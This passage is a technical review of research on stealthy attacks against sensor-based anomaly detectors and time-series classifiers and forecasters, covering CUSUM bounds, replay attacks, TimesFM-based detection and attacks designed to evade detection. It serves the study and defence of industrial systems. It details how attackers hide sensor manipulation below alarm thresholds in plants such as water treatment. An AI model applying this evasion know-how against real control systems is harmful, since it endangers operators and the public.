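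*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) proposes a detector that finds attacks earlier detectors miss by checking whether the signs of the residuals behave randomly, though it can't monitor how large the deviations are. An attacker could balance the signs by alternating between +1 and −1, but in a plant that accumulates errors slowly, the effects would mostly cancel. A forecaster with both positive and negative weights lacks this protection, since an alternating pattern may be exactly what misleads it.

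### Damage at a given false-alarm rate

Researchers usually compare detectors by the share of attacks they catch at each false-alarm rate. Urbina and colleagues point out that this comparison is useless against an attacker who adapts to stay below the threshold, because every detector catches 0% of those attacks. They instead plot the largest deviation an undetected attack can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. With a better detector, undetected attacks cause less deviation at the same false-alarm rate.

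In a plant with one sensor, a small constant residual can produce a much larger error in the state estimate. Suppose 95% of any error carries over from one step to the next, and the filter moves its estimate by half of each residual. An attacker who holds the residual at $r$ adds $0.5r$ to the error at every step, so the error settles at $0.5r / (1 - 0.95) = 10r$. The table gives the largest constant residual that never raises an alarm, for detectors with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step.

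| Detector | Largest hidden residual | Resulting error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step chi-squared | 2.58 | 26 |
| Chi-squared over 10 steps | 1.52 | 15 |
| Chi-squared over 100 steps | 1.17 | 12 |
| Chi-squared over 480 steps | 1.08 | 11 |
| CUSUM on $z_k$, with $b$ just above 1 | 1.00 | 10 |

Longer memory helps, but with diminishing returns. No window brings the hidden residual below 1, because clean squared residuals average 1 themselves. (Tunga and colleagues divide the attacker's constant residual by $\ell$ where the constraint calls for $\sqrt{\ell}$. Their attack therefore uses only a fraction $1/\ell$ of the threshold, which understates the possible damage.)

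Murguia and Ruths derive a general comparison between the first and last rows, in which the bound on the error is $\sqrt{c/b}$ times as large with the single-step test as with CUSUM. For two sensors and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, their formula gives a ratio between 1.5 and 2.1, although they describe the single-step bound as "at least two times" larger. In their simulated chemical reactor, with three sensors, a false-alarm rate of 2% and $b$ at twice its minimum, the ratio was 1.28. CUSUM's advantage is therefore modest and depends on how tightly the operator sets $b$.

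CUSUM has another advantage that the ratio doesn't reflect. To use the full allowance from the first step, the attacker must know the current value of $S_k$, which depends on readings from before the attack and which the plant never transmits. Murguia and Ruths still assume the attacker knows this value, to cover the worst case.

The bounds also require a stable plant, in which old errors die out. If errors persist, as in a tank whose level is the running total of inflow minus outflow, even a small constant residual can push the estimate further off at every step. The attacks that Tunga and colleagues call "hidden", which raise alarms exactly as often as clean data would, can do more damage than attacks that never trigger an alarm. An alarm is the same whether the residual exceeds the threshold slightly or enormously, so hidden attacks can cause arbitrarily large deviations unless the operator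 adds another check.

### Stateless and stateful tests on real equipment

Urbina and colleagues found that most of the papers they surveyed used stateless tests. They compared stateless and stateful tests on a room-sized water treatment plant, recorded traffic from a working U.S. water utility, and a simulated power grid.

In the treatment plant, both kinds of test detected a crude attack on the acidity sensor. When an attack kept the dosing pump running despite commands to switch off and falsified its status to show that it was off, only the stateful test raised an alarm. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could push the pH below 5, low enough to damage the filtration membranes, without raising an alarm. This took less than three minutes when the detector used a linear model of the process and more than five when it used the best nonlinear model. More accurate predictions therefore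 limited the damage even with the same kind of test.

In the water tank attack, the attacker reports a level that rises more slowly than the real one, so the tank overflows before the controller closes the inlet. Across 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, the stateless test prevented an overflow only with thresholds so low that false alarms were frequent. The stateful test prevented overflows at a setting that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes.

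The utility data came from a network with more than 100 controllers. CUSUM again limited undetected attacks more than the stateless test did, and predicting a signal with the help of a strongly correlated one limited them further, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two. CUSUM also did better on the simulated grid, but the stateless test did better there when the operator accepted a false alarm roughly every two and a half seconds.

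This is fairly good evidence against judging readings one at a time. It is weaker evidence about detectors that score day-long windows, which Urbina and colleagues did not compare with CUSUM. It also depends on some part of the system remaining trustworthy. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can make the readings match the predictions perfectly while the plant does something else.

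### Replay attacks

A replay attack needs no model of the plant. The attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and later replays them to the operator, in a loop if necessary, while the plant's true state changes unseen. The Stuxnet malware is the best-known example.

A replay is a global perturbation because it replaces every reading. Every window within the recording still contains real normal data, so a detector that compares each window with normal ones can catch the replay only where the recording begins or where one copy ends and the next starts.

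A residual detector may react when the replay starts, because its prediction reflects the plant's current state while the reading was recorded earlier. The Kalman filter then adjusts its estimate to the recording. After a few steps, it predicts the replayed readings about as well as it did when they were recorded, and the residuals look normal again.

A replay attack can still leave evidence over longer stretches of data. Noisy sensors almost never produce the same long sequence twice, so an exact repetition is suspicious, although an attacker with a long enough recording can avoid repeating any of it. Operators can also add a small random signal, known as a watermark, to their control commands and check whether the readings respond to it, since an old recording won't.

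### A second detector built on TimesFM

The June 2026 study *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* adds TimesFM as a second detector beside the plant's own. TimesFM predicts each sensor's next reading from the last 50 or 100. The detector estimates the covariance of the prediction errors from clean data, then applies a single-step chi-squared test to new errors. When it raises an alarm, it excludes the suspect reading from the history used for later predictions.

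This second detector doesn't accumulate residuals, so the study doesn't test whether longer memory improves detection. Any advantage this detector has comes from using a different prediction, which the attacker didn't design the attack to match.

The study first proves what the best attack on the plant's own detector looks like. The attacker wants to push the state estimate as far as possible in a chosen direction by a given time. At each step, the probability of an alarm may rise only slightly above its usual value. If the attack shifts the residual by $\delta_k$, that probability depends only on

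$$\lambda_k = \delta_k^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta_k$$

The limit on alarms therefore limits $\lambda_k$ at each step separately. Staying below the limit at one step does not raise it at another, so the best attack uses the full limit at every step, in the direction that most harms the final estimate. With one sensor, this means a shift of constant size whose sign depends on its effect on the final estimate, the same pattern as FGSM.

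A single-step detector thus gives the attacker a reason to change every reading. Ma and colleagues assert something similar about local detectors in general. The claim about single-step detectors follows from a proof, which covers linear plants with normally distributed, independent residuals and attacks fixed in advance. For nonlinear plants, there is only an approximation in the study, and it holds while the attack's effect stays small.

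#### The test systems

The linear test uses an undamped mass on a spring with three noisy sensors. The stealthy attack lasts 20 steps and shifts the scaled residual by about 0.6 standard deviations at each step. According to the theorem's formula, this raises the alarm probability per step from 0.5% to only about 1%. The plant's detector raised alarms no more often than usual, but the TimesFM detector caught the attack.

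In the replay test, the attacker recorded 21 steps and played them back on all three sensors. TimesFM raised alarms from the 20th step of the attack onwards, while the plant's detector raised alarms for only three steps. On clean data, the false-alarm rates were 0.5% for TimesFM and 2.8% for the plant's detector.

The timing suggests that the join between two copies of the recording triggered the alarm, since the first copy had almost ended. The spring's period is about 20.9 steps, so the recording covers almost exactly one oscillation and the replayed readings nearly match the true ones. The attack therefore conceals very little, which makes it an odd test of replay. The rule of keeping suspect readings out of the history may also explain part of the sustained alarm. After the first alarm, TimesFM stops following the replayed signal, whereas the plant's filter adapts to it.

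The second system is a simulation of a standard test grid with 14 nodes, 20 lines and 34 measurements. TimesFM raised alarms throughout the replay, while the grid's own detector reacted only at the beginning. However, TimesFM's false-alarm rate on clean data was somewhat too high in that experiment. The stealthy attack raised no alarm in the grid's detector, but TimesFM caught it in all ten trials.

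#### An attacker who can query both

The attacker in these tests knows nothing about the second detector, so the study also tests one who can query it as a black box. For the spring with a single sensor, the attack designed to evade only the plant's detector shifted the state estimate by 0.637. When the attacker had to evade both detectors, the average shift fell to 0.007, a 91-fold reduction.

That large reduction comes from ten trials and 20 rounds of a search that estimates gradients from random trial changes. A search of that length may fail to find a good attack, and the study calls the test preliminary. The test also gave the attacker only black-box access, which is not the worst case. An attacker with access to the model's internals can move TimesFM's predictions a long way, as the white-box attacks on the Illinois load data showed. To evade the detector, such an attacker would need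 to move the predictions towards the false readings, and nobody tested whether this is possible.

TimesFM's forecasts can also replace the suspect readings after an alarm. In the single-sensor system, this gave a smaller error in the state estimate than continuing to use the sensor's readings.

### When the detector limits the attack on a forecaster

Two of the same researchers, Anand and Pappas (2026), apply this approach to forecasting in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*. They study SpaceTime, a deep forecaster that keeps a hidden state and updates it with linear equations. Instead of placing the usual cap on the size of a perturbation, they let the attacker change the input by any amount that doesn't raise the detector's alarm rate. The defender chooses a forecaster to minimise the worst error such an attacker can cause.

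The two kinds of limit can permit quite different attacks. In some linear systems, an input can drive the internal state to very large values while barely changing the output. A detector that monitors the output would miss this attack, but a fixed energy budget would prevent it.

Anand and Pappas write the forecast of a simplified, fully linear version of SpaceTime as $y = Hu$, where $u$ is the input series and $H$ is a matrix. The largest error that a perturbation of unit energy can cause is the largest singular value of $H$, and the corresponding right singular vector is the worst perturbation. Whether that perturbation is local or global depends on the model. If the effect of past inputs on the hidden state decays quickly, the perturbation is concentrated mostly on recent readings. If the encoder is unstable, the perturbation can be concentrated on the oldest readings, and the bound on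 the error then grows exponentially with the length of the input.

#### Adversarial training and the 10% figure

The main experiment forecasts one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours. An attack follows the gradient until the next step would trigger the detector, then stops. Anand and Pappas use adversarial training, which retrains the forecaster on attacked inputs paired with the correct answers. They do this once with an autoencoder detector, which scores how badly it reconstructs the input, and once with a detector that measures the size of the forecasting error. A third version uses the conventional cap on the perturbation.

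| Training and test attack limited by | Size of attack | Error under attack (kW) | Error per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 634 | 225 | 0.35 |
| Forecast-error detector | 236 | 108 | 0.46 |
| Cap on the perturbation | 397 | 154 | 0.39 |

The paper reports a reduction of up to 10% in error per unit of attack, from 0.39 to 0.35 (8.6% before rounding). The comparison is between two kinds of adversarial training. The error itself was higher with the autoencoder because that detector let through much larger attacks.

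Anand and Pappas conclude from the last column that the autoencoder gives stronger protection, but the ranking reverses under the metric used by Urbina and colleagues. The forecast-error detector allowed less than half as much damage as the autoencoder and raised two or three false alarms a year, compared with the autoencoder's four or five a month. The autoencoder's results are also indirect evidence that a score based on familiar shapes can leave an attacker considerable room to act undetected.

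On three other datasets, adversarial training reduced the error under attack by about 3% to 16%. The largest reduction was for river flow, where the error on clean data fell from 10.62 to 7.35, but the extra error caused by the attack rose from 1.44 to 2.75.

#### Attacks without the model, and the 33% figure

Anand and Pappas also show that an attacker does not need the forecaster. Because SpaceTime is close to linear over small changes, multiplying the whole input by a factor multiplies the forecast by nearly the same factor. The attacker can then estimate how much the input can be scaled before the forecast-error detector reacts. Such an attack changes every reading but keeps the shape of the series, so any detector that rescales each window before scoring it would miss it.

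These model-free attacks caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size, which is a weak baseline. On a series of daily births in the United States, PGD raised the error only from 379.1 to 379.5, while the model-free attack raised it to 922.4. On the electricity data, the errors from the model-free attacks were within the range produced by PGD with small and moderate steps. The model-free attacks require the true future values, which an attacker would have to predict, so the experiment probably overstates what someone without the model could achieve in practice.

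### Learned forecasters on messy data

The control-theory proofs assume that residuals are independent and normally distributed with a known covariance. In the grid simulation, TimesFM's errors passed a normality test on 31 of 34 channels, but the simulated noise was itself normal. The noise in real load data may not be, and an error in the assumed noise increases the size of the attack that can go undetected. If residuals are 30% larger in winter than in summer, a CUSUM with one setting for the whole year needs $b$ above 1.04 summer standard deviations instead of 0.80, and the attacker can exploit the extra 0.24 throughout the summer.

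*Comparison of corrupted sensor data detection methods* (2017) tested CUSUM-based detectors on a fairly simple robot, both simulated and physical. Some attacks escaped every method and every combination of methods because the readings varied too much from one run to the next.

The damage formulas don't apply directly to deep forecasters either. A Kalman filter carries its estimate from step to step, so a small bias can build up for as long as the attack lasts. A forecaster that reads a fresh window of 480 hours keeps no such estimate, so a false reading has no effect once it leaves the window. But a deep network can respond sharply to patterns that no fixed matrix describes, so a bound derived for a linear model may be far too low.

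Attacks on forecasting are easier to study than attacks on plant control because the damage is the forecast error, which researchers can compute on recorded data without causing physical harm. Anand and Pappas computed this error on real electricity readings and counted false alarms on the same kind of data, but their main results use 50 inputs from a single customer.

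## Experiments with statistics computed over the whole series

A residual detector needs a model that predicts each reading, and a system that only classifies heartbeats or chemical spectra doesn't have one. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (2020), Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues instead reduced each series to a few numbers that measure how irregular it is. Their detector learns the usual range of these numbers from clean series and flags any series outside it. It detected FGSM and BIM attacks with up to 97% accuracy.

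The numbers come from two measures first developed for biological data. Physiologists devised sample entropy, and detrended fluctuation analysis came from research on DNA sequences.

### Two measures of short-range roughness

Sample entropy measures how often stretches of a series that look alike go on looking alike. To compute it, choose a short length $w$, such as 3, and compare every stretch of $w$ consecutive readings with every other. Two stretches match if every reading in one is within $r$ of its counterpart in the other, where $r$ is usually a fifth of the series' standard deviation. Let $B$ be the number of matching pairs. Then lengthen every stretch by one reading, and let $A$ be the number of pairs that match over all $w + 1$ readings. The sample entropy is

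$$SE(w, r) = -\log \frac{A}{B}$$

The ratio $A/B$ is the share of matching pairs that still match one reading later. *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 128 readings. The clean series has a sample entropy of 0.08, so about 92% of the matching pairs still match. A BIM attack raises the entropy to 0.30, which lowers the share to about 74%.

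Detrended fluctuation analysis starts from a running total of each reading's deviation from the mean:

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (x_i - \bar{x})$$

The next step is to cut this total into windows of $w$ readings and fit a straight line in each. If $\hat{y}_{w,t}$ is the height of the fitted line at step $t$, the fluctuation is the typical distance between the total and the lines:

$$F(w) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (y_t - \hat{y}_{w,t})^2}$$

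Researchers often study how quickly $F(w)$ grows with $w$, but Kim and colleagues use the value of $F(w)$ for windows of 3, 5, 7 and 9 readings. In their example, the attack raised $F(w)$ from 0.08 to 0.11.

Both measures summarise the whole series, since sample entropy compares every stretch with every other and $F(w)$ averages over all the windows. With windows this short, however, they mostly reflect changes across a few neighbouring readings. In the same example, the attack raised sample entropy most when the stretches were shortest.

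The two measures therefore detect roughness, but a global perturbation need not be rough. Adding the same constant to every reading changes neither measure. Multiplying every reading by the same factor multiplies $F(w)$ by that factor but leaves sample entropy unchanged, because $r$ scales with the series. Sample entropy would therefore not change under the scaling attack that Anand and Pappas used on SpaceTime.

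Abdu-Aguye and colleagues passed their measures to a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary around clean examples without training on any attacks. *DODEM* (2023) takes a similar approach for industrial sensors and adds two measures, the Hurst exponent for long-term memory and the Lyapunov exponent for chaotic behaviour.

### Why a crude attack stands out on a smooth series

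Suppose an attacker adds either +0.1 or −0.1 to each reading, choosing the signs independently. Each change has a variance of 0.01, so the difference between two neighbouring changes has a variance of 0.02. The attack adds 0.02 to the variance of the series' step-to-step differences, however smooth or noisy the series is.

In a smooth series, the differences between consecutive readings might have a variance of 0.0025, which corresponds to typical steps of 0.05. The attack raises the variance to 0.0225, nine times its original value. In a noisy series where the variance is 1, the attack raises it to 1.02, an increase too small to distinguish from chance variation in 480 readings.

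A local detector that raises an alarm whenever a single step is too large can also catch the attack on the smooth series. If clean steps are independent and normally distributed, a 1% false-alarm rate over the 479 steps puts the threshold at 4.25 standard deviations, or about 0.21. The attack shifts half of the steps up or down by 0.2. The other half don't change because the attack moves both neighbouring readings by the same amount. About 40% of the shifted steps cross the threshold, which gives roughly 96 alarms in one series.

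The point detector in the earlier 480-reading example missed a global attack almost every time, but that attack was much smaller than the ordinary noise. This one is twice the size of an ordinary step. Ma and colleagues' claim that local detection is ineffective therefore can't hold for every global perturbation, because a crude one on a smooth series is detectable at almost every reading.

Real series are rarely equally smooth throughout. A heartbeat recording is nearly flat between beats and very steep at the peak, so if a detector uses one threshold for all steps, that threshold has to be above the steepest clean step. The attack could then stay below the threshold even in the flat stretches. To catch the attack, a local detector would need information about which parts of the series are normally flat.

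Kim and colleagues provide some evidence of this unevenness. They compared the variance within five-reading windows of the original series and the same series after the BIM attack. In a fairly flat stretch of 41 readings, the attack raised the variance to more than five times the original at almost every point, but the increase was smaller in a stretch with large natural movements. They call this measure a ratio of standard deviations, but their formula compares squared deviations. Computing it requires the clean original, which a detector in use doesn't have.

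The variance of the differences depends on the order of the changes as well as their size. If neighbouring changes have a correlation of $c$, the attack adds $0.02(1 - c)$ to this variance. An attack that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 at every step adds 0.04, while one that varies slowly adds almost nothing.

### Recurrence plots

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023), in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, turned each series into an image. A recurrence plot is a grid of $T \times T$ entries. For a single series, the entry in row $t$ and column $u$ is

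$$R_{tu} = |x_t - x_u|$$

A regular cycle produces diagonal stripes in the plot because readings one full cycle apart are nearly equal. An attack like FGSM adds small specks throughout.

The detector applies two standard image filters to the plot. Opening removes small bright specks, and closing fills small dark gaps. Both should change a speckled plot noticeably but a clean one very little. The detector then adjusts all three images (the original and the two filtered versions) for local brightness and contrast, and fits a two-parameter bell-shaped curve to the values in each. The resulting six numbers go to a one-class SVM trained on clean series.

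This detector also finds small-scale irregularities and summarises them over the entire series. Unlike sample entropy and $F(w)$, it uses a grid that compares each reading with all the others, however far apart they are. But changing one reading affects only one row and one column. In a series of 480 readings, that is fewer than 1,000 of 230,400 entries, so a single reading would probably have to change a lot to affect the six numbers.

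#### Accuracy and speed

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar tested the detector on all 85 datasets in the 2015 edition of the UCR archive, the standard public collection for time-series classification. They took their FGSM and BIM examples from Ismail Fawaz and colleagues. They generated the PGD and momentum iterative method (MIM) examples themselves, using smaller steps to make the attacks subtler. MIM is a version of BIM in which each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones.

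The new detector ranked significantly above the 2020 one on all four attacks. It also worked on all 85 datasets, while the older detector produced unusable values on 13 of them, possibly because sample entropy has no finite value when no two longer stretches match.

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar report only the detectors' ranks, not their accuracies, so a higher rank could reflect a gain of one percentage point per dataset or of twenty. The detector also outranked four general-purpose descriptions of image texture and a set of 13 statistics from recurrence analysis. These all summarise the whole series, so the comparison doesn't show how well a detector that scores short windows would have done.

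Both one-class detectors were set to treat about a tenth of the clean training series as outliers. If they flag new clean series equally often, a system that checks one load series every hour would raise more than two false alarms a day.

Another experiment tested whether the six numbers can distinguish an attack from random noise of the same strength. In plots for two datasets, the noisy series formed a group separate from both the clean and the attacked series. However, a one-class classifier is trained only on clean series, so it would probably also flag series from a sensor that had merely become noisy.

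The recurrence detector computed its features 3.65 times as fast as the older one on average, and up to 7 times as fast. Its advantage shrinks on long series because the grid grows with the square of the length. On the longest series, with 2,709 readings, the grid has more than seven million entries, and the detector ran at 0.62 times the speed of the older one.

In all these tests, the attacker didn't know about the detector. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar left testing against attackers who do know about it to future work. Abdu-Aguye's doctoral thesis, *On Defensive Mechanisms against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Timeseries Classification* (2025), cites the limitations of detection as a reason to turn to a defence that repairs altered inputs.

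### The 2025 re-test

The test of the 2020 detector had used attacks computed against only one trained model. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an LSTM on 55 datasets from the UCR archive. They limited each change to 0.1 and computed sample entropy and $F(w)$ at all four window lengths.

They also designed an attack to evade these measures. It alters only selected intervals and keeps its changes small where the series varies little. In the example with 128 readings, it altered five neighbouring readings and still fooled the convolutional network. Sample entropy and $F(w)$ both stayed at 0.08, the same as for the clean series.

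The table shows the average accuracy in telling clean series from attacked ones, where guessing would give 0.5. The third and fourth rows show versions of BIM that each have only one of the new attack's two restrictions.

| Attack | Fully connected | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| BIM | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| BIM with smaller changes where the series is flat | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
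| BIM on selected intervals only | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Both restrictions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The paper's text also gives overall averages of 0.83 for FGSM and 0.79 for BIM, which are lower than the table's. The results for individual datasets support the table, as does a later passage that gives averages of 0.86 and 0.82.

It is also unclear how typical the 55 datasets are of the archive, which now has 128. Kim and colleagues describe the 55 as "showing a detection accuracy better than chance". If they chose the datasets for that reason, the averages for FGSM and BIM overstate how well the detector works in general.

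An accuracy of 0.87 can also result from quite different error rates. With equal numbers of clean and attacked series, the detector could wrongly flag 5% of clean series and miss 21% of attacks, or it could make both errors at a rate of 13%. At an accuracy of 0.62, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean series would miss 71% of attacks.

#### How the detector was trained

The 2020 detector was trained only on clean series. Kim and colleagues trained ordinary SVMs on both clean and attacked series, which gives the detector an advantage. Their higher detection rates therefore don't show that a detector trained only on clean data would do as well.

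The paper doesn't state explicitly whether each attack in the table had its own SVM. If each did, the low rates for the new attack mean that even a detector trained on examples of it can barely recognise it with these measures. If the SVM was trained only on FGSM and BIM, retraining it on the new attack might close part of the gap.

In a second experiment, they trained the detector on all three attacks and used it to filter series before classification. FGSM succeeded about 6% of the time, BIM between 7% and 16%, and the new attack between 41% and 53%, depending on the network. The paper's text defines a successful attack as one that passes the detector and fools the classifier, but the printed formula includes only series that passed the detector, which is a different measure.

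The choice matters for a dataset of fish outlines, where the new attack had a reported success rate of 100% against the fully connected network. In the first experiment, the detector's accuracy on this dataset was 0.82, so it must have caught at least 64% of the attacked series. Either the detector trained on all three attacks was much worse, or the 100% refers only to series that it missed. In the second case, the success rates overstate how many attacks get past the defence.

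#### Smoothness and the number of altered readings

The results for individual datasets mostly fit the roughness calculation. On spectra of olive oil, meat and wine, which are smooth curves, the detector recognised FGSM attacks with an accuracy of 0.98 or more for every network. Accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.61 on ShapeletSim, a simulated dataset that consists largely of random noise, and between 0.64 and 0.81 on household electricity use. The detector recognised even the new attack on some smooth series, with accuracies of 0.80 to 0.84 on the fish outlines.

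The version of BIM in the third row of the table can still alter the whole series, but the detector's accuracy fell by 12 to 20 percentage points once the changes became smaller in flat stretches. Much of what the detector had been finding was apparently roughness in places where the clean series has little. But the changes also became smaller overall, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their placement from the effect of their total size.

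Altering fewer readings was not enough to evade the detector. Kim and colleagues removed about half of BIM's changes from the 128-reading example while preserving the misclassification, but sample entropy fell only from 0.30 to 0.29. They also tried SparseFool, an attack from image recognition that changes very few inputs, each by as much as necessary. It changed four readings and left sample entropy at its clean value, but it raised $F(w)$ to 0.12, higher than BIM did. On five datasets, the detector's accuracy was 0.85 to 0.95 against SparseFool but only 0.50 to 0.72 against the new attack.

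A whole-series detector can therefore catch a local perturbation if its few changes are large. The new attack is harder to catch because it makes few changes, and they are small compared with the natural variation around them.

### Whether classifiers rely on short-range patterns

Measures of roughness are most useful if successful attacks tend to be rough. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* that classifiers are indeed more sensitive to "local" than to "global" information. They define local information as how a reading relates to its near neighbours, and global information as how readings relate across longer gaps. A perturbation can alter every reading and still act mainly on local information.

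The first experiment tested attacks on a convolutional classifier across 128 datasets, using a penalty to steer them towards shorter or longer gaps. Success tended to fall as the penalty was set to favour longer gaps. The second experiment compared an existing attack with a version that favours rapid fluctuations, on five kinds of network. The success rate barely changed, with the largest rise from 0.580 to 0.594, but the successful perturbations were 30% to 44% smaller.

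The rapid perturbations may be smaller only because a penalty on slow fluctuations also discourages large perturbations. Li and colleagues included a version of the attack that penalises size directly, which helps to check this. On three networks, this version succeeded about as often as the rapid one but needed perturbations 26% to 52% larger. On the other two, its perturbations were smaller, but it succeeded much less often. Rapid changes therefore seem to be an efficient way to mislead at least some of these classifiers.

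There is weaker evidence that models relying on global information are harder to attack. It comes mainly from one network, TS2V, and the results for that network are mixed. Without any defence, the rapid attack succeeded on 65% of attempts against TS2V and on 59% against MACNN, another of the five networks.

Li and colleagues say FGSM is easy to detect because of its sawtooth pattern, but they did not test any detectors. They measured how well attacks work and whether smoothing the input or adding noise weakens them. Smoothing lowered the rapid attack's success rate by only 1 to 13 percentage points. It should have stopped most attacks if they depended entirely on rapid changes, so this result suggests that an attacker can often find slower changes that work as well.

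The preference for rapid changes also has two opposing effects on detection. Independent changes of ±0.1 add 0.02 to the variance of a series' differences. If rapid fluctuations let an attacker make the changes 40% smaller, perfectly alternating changes of ±0.06 add 0.0144. That still makes the smooth series from the earlier example almost seven times rougher, so either a local or a whole-series detector could detect the perturbation. In the noisy series, roughness rises by only about 1.4%, and the perturbation has 64% less energy than one of ±0.1, which makes it harder for an energy test to find.

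## Experiments with sparse, smooth and realistic-looking perturbations

An attacker who wants to avoid the sawtooth pattern that FGSM produces can alter fewer readings, make the changes vary slowly, or keep the altered series close to shapes that occur in clean data. Each choice has a drawback. Changing fewer readings usually means changing each one more to do the same damage, and slow changes exclude the rapid fluctuations to which some classifiers are most sensitive. Whether the altered series is harder to detect depends largely on what the detector measures.

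### Sparse changes at influential readings

BlackTreeS is a black-box attack that looks for the readings with the most influence on a classifier and alters only those. Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (2023), tested it on three datasets and five neural networks. Their detector is an autoencoder that flags a series if the reconstruction error over its entire length is too large, and they didn't test a local detector.

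The main result is for an LSTM that classifies UWave, a set of hand-gesture recordings with 315 steps in three channels. The autoencoder detected 90.9% of the examples from AutoZOOM, an earlier black-box attack, but only 6.8% of those from BlackTreeS. BlackTreeS also more often made the classifier choose the wrong class the attacker wanted.

| Attack on UWave | LSTM: success | LSTM: detected | Convolutional network: success | Convolutional network: detected |
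|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 21.6% | 27.3% | 58.0% | 95.5% |
| AutoZOOM | 19.3% | 90.9% | 100% | 100% |
| BlackTreeS | 27.3% | 6.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

AutoZOOM is a weak comparison for the LSTM. It estimates the gradient by randomly changing the whole input, and these estimates are poor for recurrent networks. PGD also alters every reading but uses the true gradient, and the autoencoder detected it only 27.3% of the time. Something other than the number of altered readings must therefore explain most of the gap between AutoZOOM and BlackTreeS.

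The results for the convolutional network are stronger evidence than those for the LSTM, because BlackTreeS succeeded on all 88 test series and the autoencoder flagged only five. With the LSTM, the attack failed on 64 series. The detection rates evidently include these failures, since every rate in the table is a whole number of 88ths. BlackTreeS stops if it finds no influential readings, which can leave a series almost unchanged, and some of the 64 may have escaped detection for that reason. However, Ding and colleagues don't report how many clean series the autoencoder flags.

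They limited the number of altered readings because the autoencoder responds to the overall size of the perturbation. On UWave, the square root of the perturbation's energy had to stay below 0.08 to avoid detection. By their calculation, an attack on every value could then change each by less than 0.0001 on average, while an attack on one value in 50 could change each by 0.005. These figures are wrong because energy depends on the squares of the changes. With 945 values per series, the correct figures are about 0.0026 and 0.018, so concentrating the attack makes each change 7 times as large, not 50 times. In a sum with equal weights, the concentrated attack would have only a seventh of the effect of an attack on every value.

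A sparse perturbation can still help the attacker if a few readings have much more influence than the rest. Suppose 24 of the 480 readings in the earlier example have a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1, and the attacker again wants to shift the output by 96. The attacker only needs to change the 24 influential readings by 0.8 each. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a point detector catches this about 2% of the time and the energy test about 3%.

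If the attacker instead picks 24 readings at random, their average weight is 1.2, and each has to move by 3.3. That takes 17 times as much energy, and both tests almost always detect the attack. The attack on 12 readings in the earlier table was so conspicuous because all the weights were equal.

Ding and colleagues ran a similar comparison, testing BlackTreeS against a version that altered the same number of readings but chose them at random. On UWave, averaged over the five networks, the random version had a detection rate of 49.8% and a success rate of 27.5%, compared with 14.3% and 57.5% for the original. On the other two datasets, random choice also more than doubled the detection rate.

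The attack isn't always very sparse, either. It can alter up to 100 positions, which is half of each series in a climate dataset with 200 readings per series. The sparse attack that Ma and colleagues use to test ILID alters less, at 40%.

### Forecasters attacked at selected moments

Xiao and colleagues use plots to argue for sparse attacks on forecasters. In these plots, the few points nVITA alters are less conspicuous than the sawtooth pattern FGSM adds. nVITA finds these points with an evolutionary search that may need thousands of iterations, and it queries the model in each one.

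To save queries, Xiao and colleagues train a small convolutional network on examples from nVITA. It learns to predict from the clean series which readings to alter and by how much. If sparse attacks are this predictable, a defender could perhaps train a similar network and lower the alarm threshold at the readings it predicts an attacker would alter.

*INTARG* describes an attack on a forecaster that runs live and keeps only recent data. The forecaster predicts household electricity use one minute ahead, along with an interval that should contain the true value. The attacker acts only when this interval is unusually wide compared with recent ones, which happens at fewer than 10% of steps. *INTARG* treats a wide interval as a sign of high confidence, but it normally indicates low confidence. The attack therefore falls on the moments when demand is hardest to predict, many of them during peaks.

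The detector in this study measures local intrinsic dimensionality, where "local" refers to an input's nearest neighbours in the forecasting network's internal representation, not to time. It uses the arrangement of these neighbours to detect attacks, on the assumption that attacked inputs have unusual neighbourhoods. The paper reports the detector's performance as an F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of attacks it detects.

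On data from one household, with changes of up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the detector's F1 was 0.165 against selective FGSM and 0.248 against selective BIM. Against versions that altered about as many steps but ignored the intervals, it was 0.369 for FGSM and 0.434 for BIM. On data from 25 homes in Texas, selecting the steps lowered F1 less, from 0.279 to 0.226 for FGSM and from 0.261 to 0.232 for BIM.

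All of these scores are low. If an attacker alters 10% of the inputs, a detector that flags every input has an F1 of 0.18. The paper attributes the drop mainly to false alarms on clean inputs but gives no false-alarm rate.

The timing of the attack may explain part of the measured damage. At the attacked steps, the forecast error was up to 2.42 times as large as with the non-selective attack, but errors are probably larger at volatile moments even without an attack, and the paper doesn't report the clean error at the same steps. Timing may also explain part of the detection result, because a change of 0.05 is easier to hide when demand is swinging widely than when it is steady, as the roughness calculation for smooth and noisy series would suggest.

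### Smooth perturbations

Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, tried to remove the sawtooth while still allowing the attack to change every reading. Their attack balances misleading the classifier against the size of the perturbation, and adds a penalty on abrupt changes:

$$\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} |\delta_t - \delta_{t+1}|$$

The penalty is zero if every reading moves by the same amount, and large if the changes alternate between up and down. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the same attack without the smoothness requirement.

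To measure how smooth a series is, they average its squared second differences:

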